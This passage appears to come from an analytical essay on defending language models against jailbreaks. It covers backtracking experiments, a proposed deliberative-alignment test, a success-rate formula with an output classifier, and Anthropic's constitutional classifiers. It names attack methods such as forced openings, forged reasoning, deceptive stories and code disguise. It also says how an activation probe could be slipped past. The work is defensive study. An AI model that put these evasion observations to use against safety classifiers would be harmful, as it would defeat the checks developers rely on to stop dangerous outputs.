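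The strongest causal evidence comes from switching a defence off in a model that has learned to use it. Sel and colleagues prevented their model from emitting the markers that trigger backtracking, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1% to 18%. The rate for the ordinary model was 24%, so the ability to backtrack accounts for 17 of the 23 points of improvement. When they blocked backtracking only in the middle of an answer, the rate was 7%. Zhang and colleagues made the marker less likely in small steps, and the number of unsafe answers rose steadily until it had about doubled.

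These experiments show that reconsidering an answer can prevent harm. They may exaggerate the effect, because a model trained to correct its mistakes could become less careful to avoid them, and so do unusually badly without correction. Backtracking is also a limited kind of deliberation. The model judges at each token whether the text has become unsafe, but it does not have to weigh reasons for and against helping.

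Deliberative alignment lacks a comparable public test. A suitable experiment would train two copies of a model on the same requests and the same decisions to help or refuse. Before answering, one copy would learn to write safety reasoning and the other an equal amount of unrelated text. If the first copy resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better without refusing more harmless requests, the content of the reasoning would be the likely cause. Replacing the first copy's reasoning during an attack would then show whether its answers still depended on it.

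### A separate check

A developer can also give the decision to a system that the attacker does not occupy. A classifier that reads the finished answer has no puzzle to solve and no half-written sentence to complete. Suppose it catches a share *d* of the harmful answers that the model lets through. The rescue-test formula then becomes:

*attack success = (1 − pc) × (1 − d)*

In the earlier invented example of suppression, the attack succeeded 81% of the time. A classifier with a *d* of 0.9 would reduce this to 8.1%. In the example of deception, the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time. If the same story also misled the classifier, so that *d* was only 0.15, the rate would still be 73.5%.

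Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-known system of this kind. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a model generate examples of each, and trains classifiers on them to screen what users send and what Claude writes. In Anthropic's 2025 evaluation on automatically generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a later public challenge, four people still passed every level.

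A newer version of the classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2026, reads the request and the answer together. The earlier classifiers had missed answers in disguised language and harmful material that attackers split into innocent-looking pieces. The new system first runs a very cheap test on Claude's activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that this costs about a fortieth as much as running the larger classifier on everything, and that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

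This design makes the defence less independent of Claude, because it relies on a test that reads Claude's activations. Disguising a request as computer code weakened the harm signal inside Llama-3.1-8B. An attack that did the same to Claude might get past the test, and the exchange would then never reach the larger classifier.

A classifier needs context from the conversation to recognise a harmful request that an attacker has spread over several messages, but the *LongGuard* experiments showed that surrounding text can also make it miss a harmful passage.

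A classifier should work best against forced openings, skipped thinking and forged reasoning, which change how the model reaches its answer but leave the harmful content visible. Deception is harder to stop when the answer has legitimate uses and only the user's purpose makes it dangerous, because a classifier that reads only the conversation has no more information about the user than the model does.
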